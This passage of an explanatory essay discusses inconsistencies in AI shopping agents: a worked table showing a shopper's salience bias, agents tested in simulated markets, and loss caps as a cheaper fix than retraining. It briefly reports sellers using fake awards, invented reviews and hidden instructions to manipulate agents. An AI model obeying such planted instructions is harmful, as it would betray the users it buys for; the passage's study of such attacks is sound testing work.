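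AI can also expose an inconsistency in the person it serves. Guo and colleagues model shoppers who give too much weight to whichever feature stands out, price or quality. Take a shopper with these options (the numbers are invented):

| Product | Worth to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £100 | £62 | £60 |
| B | £80 | Not on offer | £45 |
| C | £40 | £30 | £30 |

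Without AI, the shopper compares A with C. The difference in quality stands out, so they buy A and gain £38. An AI assistant then correctly identifies A and B as the two best products. When the shopper compares A with B, A's higher price stands out. If the £15 saving from choosing B feels like £22.50, it outweighs the £20 difference in value. The shopper's habit of overweighting whatever stands out, which was harmless when they compared A with C, then leads them to buy B. They gain £35, £3 less than before, even though A is still available and has become cheaper.

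This inference would be weaker if determined testers regularly moved agents into new markets and tried to exploit their known inconsistencies without finding a way to make them lose money. Some agents do resist certain kinds of attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly responded when businesses in the simulated market used fake awards, invented reviews or hidden instructions. But in some of the same markets, it accepted the first offer every time.

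### Leaving harmless inconsistencies alone

Repairing an inconsistency can introduce a new fault. Some of Dragonevskiy's models became less accurate when they learned not to contradict themselves, and the update that reversed Gemini's preference between rows could have upset sellers and users who had adjusted to the old preference. Repair can also cost more than the fault, since one that costs users 1p ten times a day costs them £36.50 a year in total, which is less than the cost of an engineer's time to fix it.

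A fault can cost more if somebody can trigger it deliberately. If they triggered the same 1p fault in 1% of ten million daily purchases, it would cost £1,000 a day. Before leaving an inconsistency alone, a developer should therefore estimate how much an exploiter could take as well as how much users are losing now.

A limit on losses may be cheaper and safer than retraining the model. For example, a developer could stop a shopping agent from paying more than 5% above the price of an equally good product. The agent might still prefer the product in the top row, but if an equally good lamp cost £20, it could overpay by at most £1. If both lamps cost £20, the preference would do no harm and would help the agent choose between them.
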